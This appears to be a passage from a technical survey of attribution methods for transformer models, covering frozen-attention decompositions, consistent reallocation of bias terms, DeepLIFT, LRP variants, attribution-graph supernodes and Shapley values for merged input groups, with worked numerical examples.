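|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and residual | (3, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (7, 1) | (7, 1) |
| Normalization | (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Linear layer | (0.6, −0.6) | (1.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0) | (1.8, −0.4) | (2, −0.4) |
| ReLU | (0.6, 0) | (1.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Final residual | (3.6, 0) | (5.2, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (8.8, 1) | (9, 1) |

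The analyst fills the column for the merged tokens by passing the pair's component through the layer as a single vector. At every step, this component equals the sum of the components of tokens 1 and 2, and merging the tokens doesn't change the bias component.

Group additivity requires the fixed ReLU matrix here. After the linear layer, token 2 contributes 0.2 to the lower coordinate and token 1 contributes −0.6. The total is negative, so the matrix sets both contributions to 0. Applying ReLU to each component separately would leave token 2 with 0.2 but give the merged pair 0, violating group additivity.

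### How much freezing leaves out

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that freezing ignores part of the inputs' influence, and tested how large that part is. They measured the gradient, which indicates how strongly the output responds to small changes in the inputs. They let it pass only through the quantities they freeze (the attention weights and scales) in one run, and only through the vectors that those quantities multiply in another.

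| Average gradient norm | Through attention weights and scales | Through the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of short film reviews) | 0.000573 | 10.35 |
| IMDB (sentiment of long film reviews) | 0.000146 | 1.55 |
| WMT14 (English–German translation) | 2.26 | 15.05 |

The vectors' gradient is more than 10,000 times as large for sentiment but only about seven times as large for translation, so attention weights and scales matter more in translation.

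These ratios probably make freezing look safer than it is. If each run blocks the other route in every layer, a path that goes through an attention weight in one layer and through the vectors in the next counts toward neither figure, although freezing discards it. Suppose that in each of 12 layers, a tenth of the influence goes through the frozen quantities and nine tenths through the vectors. Paths that use only the frozen quantities would carry almost none of the influence (0.1¹²). Paths that use only the vectors would carry 0.9¹², or 28 percent, so freezing would lose the other 72 percent.

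A more direct test compares the same attribution method before and after freezing. Yang and colleagues did this with integrated gradients by deleting the tokens with the highest scores and recording how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. A larger drop suggests that the deleted tokens mattered more to the prediction. Freezing increased the drop from 43.60 to 45.58 on SST-2 and from 30.56 to 46.08 on IMDB, and reduced it slightly on translation, from 68.23 to 67.92. For these models, freezing did little harm to the ranking of the most important tokens. The test does not show whether the sizes of the shares are right, which matters more when an analyst adds them up.

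The main objection to freezing is that part of a transformer's computation determines where to attend. If token 1 determines how much attention token 2 receives, attribution on the frozen network gives token 2 all the credit for what the attention head copies from it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a likely case in *Circuit Tracing*. They gave a language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In their analysis, which freezes attention, "National" had very little influence on the answer. They suspect that it mainly affected the attention weights, which their method does not explain.

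Even with fixed attention weights, a group's component in the frozen network does not predict how the output would change if the group were removed. Setting x₁ to zero in the two-token example changes the normalization scale and switches on the lower coordinate of the feed-forward block. The final state goes from (9, 1) to about (6.26, 1.34), so removing token 1 subtracts about (2.74, −0.34), whereas its component was (3.6, 0). Yang and colleagues proved consistency for the frozen network, but the original network's output can still depend on combinations of inputs that this division does not capture.

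### Methods that keep vectors and methods that keep scores

Other decompositions freeze the same quantities but differ in what they pass from layer to layer. Modarressi and colleagues describe two earlier methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, that split each hidden state into vectors within a layer and then reduce each vector to a single score. GlobEnc uses the vector's length, while ALTI uses its distance from the attention block's output. Both methods ignore the feed-forward blocks and combine layers by rollout, which multiplies the tables of scores from successive layers.

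The length of a sum of vectors generally differs from the sum of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, but their sum, (0, 8), has length 8, not 10. A group's score therefore depends on whether the analyst adds its vectors before measuring the length or measures each length and then adds. Lengths also don't show how the vectors affect later layers. If the next layer uses only the first coordinate, the two contributions cancel, but a method that keeps only the lengths cannot detect this.

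DecompX avoids both problems by passing the vectors themselves through every layer, including the feed-forward blocks and the final classifier, much as the decomposition of Yang and colleagues does. However, it divides the biases among the tokens in proportion to absolute values, so the shares again depend on the partition.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and works backward. At each linear layer, it divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the neuron's value. If a neuron's value of 10 consists of 6 from one input and 4 from another, and its relevance is 5, the inputs receive 3 and 2. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with a variant called AttnLRP and with ALTI-Logit, the method that Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues used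 to explain GPT-2's choice between "has" and "have".

| Method | Attention weights | Feed-forward blocks | Carried between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc, ALTI | fixed | ignored | scores for pairs of tokens |
| ALTI-Logit | fixed | kept as separate terms | scores for pairs of tokens |
| DecompX | fixed | traced to the inputs | vectors |
| Yang and colleagues | fixed | traced to the inputs | vectors |
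| LRP | fixed | traced to the inputs | scores for neurons |
| AttnLRP | traced to the inputs | traced to the inputs | scores for neurons |

LRP carries scores but, unlike GlobEnc, remains additive. Arras and colleagues show that one can compute LRP by fixing the attention weights and scales, taking the gradient of the logit and multiplying it by the input. In a ReLU transformer, this gradient consists of the unembedding column and the matrices Wᵢ. LRP's token scores are therefore the logit shares of the components that Yang and colleagues define, apart from the effect of a small constant that LRP adds for numerical stability. Passing a whole group through the frozen network gives the same score as adding up its members' LRP scores.

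Fixing the attention weights seems to make explanations more accurate for some models but not others. Arras and colleagues tested on 29,000 natural sentences whether each method could identify the subject that determines a verb's form. They averaged 1/rank over the sentences, where rank is the position of the subject's highest-ranked token in the list of scores, so a perfect result is 1.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP |
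|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | not tested | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 |

The methods that hold attention fixed did better on GPT-2, and AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama. Larger versions of the models showed the same pattern. Arras and colleagues could not explain the pattern.

### Products and the order of multiplication

Attention multiplies a weight by a vector, so AttnLRP needs a rule for products to trace relevance through the attention weights. Its rule gives half of the relevance to each factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relevance each input receives then depends on how the network groups its multiplications. Its example is the product x₁·x₂·x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, x₃ receives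 12 and the other inputs receive 6 each. If it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), x₁ receives 12 instead.

With all inputs equal to 1, this product is the three-input AND, and the arrangement (x₁·x₂)·x₃ gives shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Inputs 1 and 2 together get 1/2, which is also their Shapley value when an analyst merges them into one word. Here the brackets in the program have the same effect as that merger. The sum of a group's AttnLRP scores is the same in every partition, but only because the program has already grouped the inputs.

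You et al. also trained two small image classifiers that compute the same function but multiply their attention matrices in a different order. The AttnLRP scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while their leave-one-out scores were identical. Both networks used attention without softmax, which normally turns raw attention scores into weights. In standard transformers, the softmax comes between the multiplications and prevents this reordering, so the experiment does not show how much the problem affects them.

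AttnLRP's rule for the softmax does not preserve the total relevance, as Arras et al. note, so the scores need not sum to the logit. For BERT, You et al. found that fixing the attention weights raised the scores' correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 on SST-2, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on IMDB. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. However, leave-one-out is a debatable standard for shares because it is neither complete nor group additive.

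### Grouping nodes in attribution graphs

Since at least 2024, researchers have applied the same linearization inside the network to trace how a model reaches an answer. Ameisen and colleagues replace the feed-forward blocks with features, units that often respond to a recognizable concept such as "Texas" or "say a capital city". They add error terms so that the replacement reproduces the original output exactly on the given text, and they freeze attention weights and normalization scales. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens, and the edge from node s to node t has the weight

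A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the strength of the linear connection. A feature's value before its activation function is the sum of its incoming edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the construction to models that also process images, and this 2026 paper states the same exact sum.

Even after pruning, a graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers combine related ones into supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to different forms of the word "digital", and Ameisen and colleagues group them because only the initial D matters for the acronym. A supernode is a group in the sense used so far, except that its members can be internal features as well as inputs.

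Because direct effects in the frozen network are linear, the edge from a supernode to a single node must be the sum of its members' edges if it is to represent their joint direct effect. Suppose that nodes A, B and C have edges of 5, 3 and −2 to a feature, so the feature's value before activation is 6. Merging A and B gives an edge of 8, and C's edge stays at −2.

To merge targets, the analyst must also decide how to define the merged target's value. The edges into the supernode are sums if this value is the sum of the members' pre-activation values, and averages if it is their average. Published methods differ on how to combine nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models, merges nodes at different positions while preserving the total attribution exactly. This reduces graphs of about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000.

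*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines edge weights between single neurons, but summarizes a supernode by averaging over its neurons. The summary records how much each input token contributes to the group and how much the group contributes to each possible output. If two neurons contribute 6 and 2 to a logit, the average is 4, but their joint contribution is 8. The averages are therefore not group additive, and reading them as contributions would understate the role of large groups. They are used to help a language model describe the group in words, which requires only their relative sizes.

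Sums can also mislead because edges of 5 and −5 add to 0, making two active nodes look irrelevant. *DifFRACT* notes that merging positions can hide such cancellations. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to affect later nodes in the same direction, and Arora and colleagues designed their grouping algorithm to keep opposing effects apart. With 16 groups, 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4 percent for a standard clustering algorithm.

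Different annotators will still produce different groups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model short descriptions of the features and let it form supernodes without considering the edges. On 15 graphs, human annotators had placed an average of 34 features in about seven groups, while the language model placed an average of 208 in about eight when it considered every feature. If edges are summed, a node that both annotations leave ungrouped has the same direct effect on any single target in both. This is not guaranteed if edges are averaged over a supernode's members.

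Researchers can test these graphs by changing the features in a supernode and checking whether later features and the output respond as the edges predict. Ameisen and colleagues found broad agreement, with some deviations. But they kept the attention weights fixed in these experiments too, so the agreement is not evidence that freezing attention is harmless.

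## Sharing out the bias terms without breaking consistency

The linear decomposition of a frozen transformer has a component for each group of inputs and one more for the biases. The bias component can be large. In an example from njunlp's *PyDec*, the software that accompanies the method of Yang and colleagues, a tiny network has outputs of 0.2751 and 0.3626. The biases account for 0.1497 and 0.2461 of these, more than half in both cases. Yang and colleagues argue that some of the bias component belongs to the inputs, and they look for a way to divide it among them while preserving consistency.

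### How the inputs affect the bias component

Yang and colleagues interpret the bias component as a prior guess that the model makes without any inputs. For instance, a language model may favor "The" as the first word of a sentence before it has seen any text. Such a guess should not depend on the inputs, but in the frozen network it does, because the inputs help determine which neurons ReLU switches off.

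Suppose the biases contribute −1 to a neuron. If the inputs contribute 0.9, the neuron's value is −0.1, so ReLU sets it to 0 and every component of the output is 0. If the inputs contribute 1.1, the value is 0.1 and ReLU doesn't change it, so the output has an input component of 1.1 and a bias component of −1. The output has risen by only 0.1, but the bias component has jumped from 0 to −1.

This effect can carry a lot of information. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that an image classifier reached more than 30 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, using only its bias term. If the bias term had been the same for every picture, the classifier would have given the same answer every time, and its accuracy would have been about 1 percent.

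Yang and colleagues therefore redefine the bias component of a ReLU output. Let h be the neuron's value before ReLU, p(g) the part of it that comes from group g, and b the part that comes from the biases, so that h = Σ p(g) + b. Let d be 1 if h is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, so that relu(h) = d·h. The frozen network assigns d·p(g) to each group and d·b to the biases. Under the new definition, the biases receive relu(b), which the inputs cannot affect at this step. This leaves a remainder,

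R = d·b − relu(b),

which goes to the groups with weights α(g) that sum to 1:

share of g = d·p(g) + α(g)·R.

The remainder is 0 unless h and b have opposite signs. If h and b are both positive, d·b and relu(b) both equal b, and if h and b are both negative, d·b and relu(b) both equal 0. In the earlier example of a layer with two tokens, h and b did not have opposite signs in either coordinate, so the new definition would leave that table unchanged.

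Across many layers, the new bias component is what the frozen network would output if every input embedding were zero and only the ReLUs were recomputed. It still varies somewhat between texts, because the attention weights and normalization scales come from the actual text.

### Two rules for the remainder

Yang and colleagues consider two ways to set the weights. The signed rule divides each group's part by the sum of the parts:

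α(g) = p(g) / Σ p.

The absolute-value rule ignores the signs:

α(g) = |p(g)| / Σ |p|.

ACD, an earlier method described in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), already divided the bias of a linear layer between a phrase and the rest of the text in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions.

Suppose one group contributes 3 to a neuron, another contributes −1 and the biases contribute −1. The neuron's value is 1, so ReLU outputs 1. The new bias component is relu(−1) = 0, which leaves a remainder of −1 to share between the groups. Under the signed rule, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2, so the shares are 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Under the absolute-value rule, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so the shares are 2.25 and −1.25. Both pairs sum to the output of 1.

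Now suppose that the analyst splits the first group into two, which contribute 5 and −2.

| Rule | Groups contribute 3 and −1 | Groups contribute 5, −2 and −1 | Sum for the split group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network (biases keep −1) | 3, −1 | 5, −2, −1 | 3 |
| Signed | 1.5, −0.5 | 2.5, −1, −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Absolute-value | 2.25, −1.25 | 4.375, −2.25, −1.125 | 2.125 |

With the signed rule, the two new shares add up to the old one and the other group keeps its −0.5. With the absolute-value rule, the new shares add up to 2.125 instead of 2.25, and the other group's share moves from −1.25 to −1.125 even though that group hasn't changed. This happens because 5 and −2 count as 7 when separate but as 3 when combined. The two rules agree only when all the parts have the same sign or there is no remainder to divide.

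### Why the signed rule is the only consistent one

Yang and colleagues prove that no other continuous way of calculating the weights makes the decomposition consistent. The argument runs as follows.

1. The terms d·p(g) already add up when groups merge. If the shares are to add up as well, and the remainder is not 0, the weights must do so too: α(g₁) + α(g₂) = α(g₁ ∪ g₂).
2. The proof assumes that a group's weight is a function of the group's own part and the list of all groups' parts.
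3. Merge all the groups other than g. By consistency, the weight of g stays the same, but the list now contains only p(g) and s − p(g), where s is the sum of all the parts. The weight therefore depends only on p(g) and s, and one can write it as A(s, p(g)).
4. Together with step 1, this gives A(s, x) + A(s, y) = A(s, x + y) for all x and y, which is known as Cauchy's equation. It implies that half of x gets half the weight of x, a third of x gets a third, and so on for every fraction.
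5. If A is continuous, the same holds for every real multiple, so A(s, x) = c·x for some number c that may depend on s.
6. The weights sum to 1, so c·s = 1 and c = 1/s. This is the signed rule.

Continuity is a mild requirement, since the other solutions of Cauchy's equation are too irregular to use in practice. The assumption in step 2 is more restrictive. If the weights could also depend on the number of inputs in a group, a group with k of the m inputs could receive k/m of the remainder. This rule is continuous, and the weights add up in every partition. In the example, each of the three inputs would receive −1/3, and the first two would have a joint share of 3 − 2/3 = 7/3 whether or not the analyst merges them.

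A good reason to reject that rule is that an input with no effect on the neuron would still receive part of the remainder. But the rule is consistent. The signed rule is the only consistent one among rules that calculate the weights from the parts alone.

The last step of the proof also fails when s = 0, since no number c satisfies c·0 = 1. That case needs no weights, because h equals b and the remainder is 0.

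### Exploding weights and bounded shares

Yang and colleagues warn that the signed weights become very large when s is close to 0 but not equal to it, which degrades the algorithm's performance. The weights do become very large, but the resulting shares need not. Suppose two groups contribute 100 and −99.9 and the biases contribute −0.05. The groups' parts sum to 0.1, so the weights are 1,000 and −999. Multiplying these by −0.05 gives −50 and 49.95, so the shares are 100 − 50 = 50 and −99.9 + 49.95 = −49.95, both smaller in size than the parts they came from.

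This holds in general, as one can see by inserting the signed weights into the definition of a share:

share of g = d·p(g) + (p(g)/s) · (d·b − relu(b))

= (p(g)/s) · (d·s + d·b − relu(b))

= p(g) · [relu(h) − relu(b)] / (h − b).

The last line uses s = h − b and d·h = relu(h). The fraction is the slope of the line joining the points on the graph of ReLU at b and h. The graph has a slope of 0 or 1, so the slope of the line lies between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, therefore, no share can be larger in size than the group's part, however large the weights are.

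It is also easy to see from the formula that the signed rule is consistent. The rule multiplies every group's part by the same number, which depends only on h and b, and these do not change when groups merge.

The absolute-value rule has more stable weights, but it has no such bound. In the example above, it turned a part of −1 into a share of −1.25. Its shares can also be larger than the signed ones. When the groups contribute 100 and −99.9, it gives shares of 99.975 and −99.925, about twice the size of the signed shares.

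On a computer, dividing by a very small s can still be inaccurate, since s may consist mostly of rounding error. The documentation of *PyDec* warns that errors can grow to an unacceptable size in deep networks, and recommends double precision, which makes them almost negligible. An analyst can also avoid dividing by s. The slope is 1 if h and b are both positive and 0 if both are negative. If their signs differ, the slope is the positive one divided by |h| + |b|, which involves no subtraction of nearly equal numbers.

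Yang and colleagues instead switch rules. They measure the stability of a neuron by

r = |Σ p| / Σ |p|,

and use the absolute-value rule if r is below a threshold λ and the signed rule otherwise. With λ = 0 the rule is always the signed one, and with λ = 1 the result is the same as under the absolute-value rule. In between, the choice of rule itself depends on the partition. For the neuron above, r is 2/4 = 0.5 with two groups and 2/8 = 0.25 with three. A threshold of 0.3 would thus select the signed rule before the split and the absolute-value rule after it, and the first group's total would go from 1.5 to 2.125.

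The slope formula is also quick to apply to the three-input AND, which a single neuron can compute as relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). The frozen network assigns 1 to each input and −2 to the bias. Here h = 1 and b = −2, so the slope is 1/3 and each input gets 1/3, which is also its Shapley value. But if we merge inputs 1 and 2 into one word, the word gets 2/3 and input 3 still gets 1/3, whereas input 3's Shapley value would rise to 1/2.

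These shares don't depend on the partition, but they depend on how the network computes its output. The network relu(relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 1) also outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1. Its inner neuron has a slope of 1/2, so inputs 1 and 2 each contribute 1/2 to the outer neuron, and input 3 contributes 1. The outer neuron also has a slope of 1/2, so the final shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

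### The same rule in DeepLIFT

The signed rule turns out to be a special case of an older one. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, a method that explains how the output differs from the output on a reference input. Each neuron has a reference value, which is its value when the network runs on the reference input. For a function with a single input, such as ReLU, their Rescale rule multiplies contributions by the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this factor as

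[f(z) − f(z₀)] / (z − z₀),

where z is the neuron's value before the activation function f, and z₀ is the reference value.

If the reference sets all embeddings to zero, the reference value of a neuron in the frozen network is its bias part b, and the Rescale factor is the slope derived above. The signed rule of Yang and colleagues is therefore DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference, applied to a transformer with fixed attention weights and scales. They cite DeepLIFT among other attribution methods but do not mention this connection.

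The motivation was similar too. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a neuron with a bias of −10. When scores are computed by multiplying the gradient by the input, the input's score jumps from 0 to 10 as the input passes 10, and the bias's score jumps from 0 to −10. Under Rescale, the input's score rises from 0 without a jump, and the bias never gets a score because it is part of the reference output.

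In DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues handle small denominators differently. When a neuron is close to its reference value, they replace the ratio with the gradient, which is 0 or 1 for ReLU. All groups still use the same factor, so group additivity still holds. The shares may not sum exactly to the total, but the error is at most |h − b|, which is tiny in these cases. Switching to the absolute-value rule would preserve the total but lose additivity.

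The connection also suggests a way to handle other activation functions. Yang and colleagues write that their algorithms have difficulty with functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, but the Rescale rule applies to any function of a single input. Its factor is the average slope of f between b and h, so it can't exceed 1 for tanh or 1/4 for the sigmoid. Ancona and colleagues found that the simpler ratio f(z)/z, used in layer-wise relevance propagation, can become extremely large for the sigmoid, because the sigmoid is not 0 at z = 0. Subtracting the reference output removes this problem.

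Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's scores need not sum to the change in output when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention multiplies two such quantities, but freezing makes one of them constant, so completeness holds for the frozen network.

In a network without biases, the two decompositions of Yang and colleagues coincide, because the bias part b is 0 at every neuron and there is nothing to reallocate. The linear layers of Llama models, for example, have no biases.

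The signed rule shares a known weakness of the Rescale rule. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that computes the minimum of two inputs as i₁ − relu(i₁ − i₂). If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the reference is 0, the Rescale rule assigns the whole output of 2 to the second input, although the output would be 0 if the first were 0. To correct this, they propose the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and averages the effect of adding each one before and after the other. In this example, it assigns 1 to each input.

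RevealCancel is not group additive when applied directly to groups. Suppose three groups contribute 5, −2 and 3 to a neuron with a bias part of −1, so the output is 5. Their shares are 3.75, −1 and 2.25. If the first two groups merge, their joint contribution is 3, the same as the third group's, so by symmetry each gets 2.5. The third group's share rises by 0.25 even though it was not part of the merger.

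Even so, RevealCancel did better in some of the tests by Shrikumar and colleagues. They trained a network to detect whether a DNA sequence contained two short patterns at once, which is a two-input AND. The Rescale rule sometimes missed one of the patterns, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. But keeping Rescale in the earlier layers reduced noise.

### Deletion tests from 2023

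Yang and colleagues tested their decompositions on models that were standard at the time. For sentiment analysis, they used a 12-layer RoBERTa, with ReLU in place of GELU, on short film reviews from SST-2 and long ones from IMDB. For translation, they trained a transformer from scratch on WMT14. They computed explanations for the test data, using a random sample of 2,000 reviews for IMDB.

Their measure was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in probability in the deletion test that they also used to check the effect of freezing:

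AOPC = average of [ P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without its top tokens) ],

where x is the input and ŷ is the model's prediction for the full input. Yang and colleagues deleted 20 percent of the tokens for sentiment and four tokens for translation, where they also averaged over the steps of generating a sentence. The table gives the values in percentage points.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | WMT14 |
|---|---|---|---|
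| Random scores | 5.69 | 3.33 | 30.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.60 | 30.56 | 68.23 |
| Leave-one-out | 53.29 | 59.67 | 68.83 |
| Frozen network, separate bias component | 48.94 | 81.63 | 66.98 |
| Frozen network, bias reallocated (λ = 0.1) | 57.69 | 87.11 | 67.95 |

Reallocating the bias raised the score by 8.75 points on SST-2, 5.48 on IMDB and 0.97 on WMT14. The resulting method did best of those tested on both sentiment datasets, but slightly worse than leave-one-out and integrated gradients on translation. Yang and colleagues point out that leave-one-out closely resembles the test when the test deletes only a few tokens. Leave-one-out did much worse on long reviews, probably because deleting one word out of hundreds hardly changes the prediction.

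The method was also fast. On IMDB it took about 2 seconds per review, compared with 58 for integrated gradients.

Yang and colleagues compared the signed and absolute-value rules by varying the threshold λ from 0 to 1 on SST-2 and WMT14. Scores were highest near λ = 0.1, which mostly uses the signed rule. They were slightly lower with the purely signed rule, and they declined above 0.1 as the absolute-value rule was used more. The best and worst scores differed by about 1.5 points on SST-2 and 0.2 points on WMT14. Yang and colleagues conclude from the decline that better consistency leads to better explanations.

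The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The winning mixture is not consistent, and the fully consistent rule came second. The differences are also small for single runs without error bars. According to the paper's checklist, error bars were left out because the results are not randomized, but another training run or another set of test sentences could have changed the results. SST-2 has 1,821 test sentences, and if deletion either reversed a prediction or barely affected it, each average would have a standard error of about one point. Comparing two rules on the same sentences is more precise, but we cannot tell how much more without the results for individual sentences.

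Comparing results across the two experiments counts against the conclusion more directly. On SST-2, the frozen network with a separate bias component, which is fully consistent, scored 48.94, while the inconsistent absolute-value rule scored about 56. The inconsistent rule also scored higher on WMT14, by roughly 0.8 points. Returning part of the bias to the inputs seems to have mattered far more than doing so consistently. AOPC is a poor test of consistency anyway, because it ranks tokens within a single partition and doesn't compare partitions.

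Yang and colleagues also used the purely signed rule to examine individual errors. More than half of the model's mistakes on SST-2 involved sentences whose overall sentiment was the opposite of that of their emotional words. One was "if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure", which the model rated as negative. The decomposition gave high scores to both occurrences of "failure", while leave-one-out and integrated gradients missed the first. The model changed its answer only when both words were masked, which supports the decomposition's scores. Leave-one-out has trouble with repeated evidence like this because when one "failure" is removed, the other still sustains the prediction.

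### Source and prefix in hallucinated translations

Researchers had suspected for some time that translation systems rely too much on the prefix (the words already generated) when they hallucinate, producing fluent translations unrelated to the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tested this by inserting a marker for an unknown word into the prefix to provoke hallucinations. It counted a translation as hallucinated if its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The system largely ignored the source in these cases.

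Yang and colleagues compared 50 hallucinated and 50 sound translations from the training data. For each translation, they averaged the prefix's percentage of the contribution over all generated tokens. Their own method, integrated gradients and leave-one-out all generally gave the prefix a larger share in the hallucinated translations, but only their method separated the two sets clearly. For the mistranslated hotel review described earlier, integrated gradients showed no clear pattern from token to token, and leave-one-out gave the prefix a large share even in the sound translation used for comparison.

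This is a useful application of group shares, but 100 examples is a small sample, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how they identified the hallucinated ones. The result also does not show that consistency caused the separation, because all the examples used the same two groups and the three methods differ in many other ways.

A low source share may also not be a general sign of hallucination. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) used the total contribution of the source tokens to detect naturally occurring hallucinations. It found that signals from inside the model worked well, although comparing the meanings of the source and the translation worked even better. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) provoked hallucinations by altering the source sentence instead of the prefix, and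 found that the source contribution was slightly higher than in the original translations, by about 0.1. The pattern of the contributions distinguished the hallucinations, with contributions concentrated at the beginning of the source and hardly changing as the translation progressed.

A likely explanation is that the method of producing hallucinations affects the result. Tampering with the prefix may itself make the model rely more on the prefix, which would partly account for the low source share.

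Later studies have found the same pattern in particular settings. In simultaneous translation, where the system starts before the source sentence is complete, *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2024) found that the system relied more on the prefix than on the source when it produced hallucinated words, and that reducing this reliance could alleviate the problem. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) studied language models that translate after seeing a few example translations in the prompt, which adds further groups to the partition. A low source contribution was an especially good predictor of hallucinations in which the model copied one of those examples word for word.

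## Why attributions computed from masked inputs depend on the grouping

The linear decomposition of a frozen transformer is consistent across groupings because it adds up vectors inside the network. Masking methods use only the network's outputs, and the grouping determines which outputs they can compare. This is why, in the three-input AND, the word made of inputs 1 and 2 had a Shapley value of 2/3 when the analyst added the two inputs' values, but 1/2 when the analyst scored the word directly. Game theorists have shown that no other complete rule avoids this problem without giving up something else.

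### The merged game

When an analyst treats several inputs as one unit, the masking procedure keeps or removes them together. The masked outputs that remain available under a partition P form the merged game. For a set A of groups, the output of the merged game is

v_P(A) = v(all the inputs in the groups in A).

The AND has eight masked outputs, one for each subset of its three inputs. When inputs 1 and 2 are grouped into a single word, only four remain: the outputs with nothing present, with only the word, with only input 3, and with everything. The analyst no longer learns what the network outputs when only one of inputs 1 and 2 is present.

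In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use the merged game to extend the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out scores from single inputs to groups. They warn that changing the partition changes the game, so scores from different partitions are not directly comparable.

Merging inputs into groups can change how the Shapley value divides an interaction I(T). The interaction contributes to a masked output only if all the members of T are present. In the merged game, this happens when every group that contains a member of T is present. The Shapley value therefore divides I(T) equally among those groups, however many members of T each one contains.

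Suppose that the inputs in a set S merge and all other inputs stay separate. If T has at least one member in S, it now involves 1 + |T \ S| units, where |T \ S| is the number of members of T outside S. The merged group counts as one unit, and so does each outside member. The Shapley value of the merged group is therefore

φ(S) = Σ I(T) / (1 + |T \ S|), summed over all sets T with at least one member in S.

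The AND has only one interaction, T, which contains all three inputs and has value 1. If S consists of inputs 1 and 2, input 3 is the only member of T outside S, so φ(S) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

### Which interactions cause the gap

When all inputs are separate, each member of T receives I(T)/|T|. Let k be the number of members of T inside S, and r the number outside. The members' own values then include k/(k + r) of the interaction, while the direct value of the group includes 1/(1 + r) of it. Subtracting the direct value from the sum gives

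sum of members' values − φ(S) = Σ I(T) · r(k − 1) / [(k + r)(1 + r)].

The fraction is 0 if T lies entirely inside the group (r = 0) or has only one member in it (k = 1). The gap therefore comes only from interactions that include at least two members of the group and at least one input outside it. For the word in the AND, k = 2 and r = 1, so the gap is 1/(3 · 2) = 1/6, the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

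The table shows how much of a single interaction of size 1 goes to a group under each method.

| Members of T in the group | Members outside | Sum of members' values | Direct value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 1 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 2/5 |

The last row could describe an answer that requires nine sentences from each of two documents. If the analyst merges the sentences of the first document but not those of the second, the first document receives 1/10. Merging the second document's sentences as well raises the first document's share to 1/2, even though its own grouping hasn't changed.

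Only interactions among three or more inputs can cause a gap, so a network whose interactions never involve more than two inputs has no gap under any partition. The example Naudot and colleagues use to introduce the merged game has only pairwise interactions. Each of three players is worth 1 alone, and one of them adds a further 1 for every other player present. The Shapley values are 2, 1.5 and 1.5. If the player whose value is 2 is merged with one of the others, the merged unit's Shapley value is 3.5, the same as the sum of their separate values.

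Merging inputs can also raise their combined value. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are present, and 0 otherwise. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. Every pair has an interaction of 1, and the interaction of all three is 1 − 3 = −2. Merging inputs 1 and 2 produces a gap of −2 · 1/6 = −1/3, so their combined value rises from 2/3 to 1 and input 3's value falls from 1/3 to 0. Input 3 no longer affects the output because the merged group supplies either both of the inputs needed or neither.

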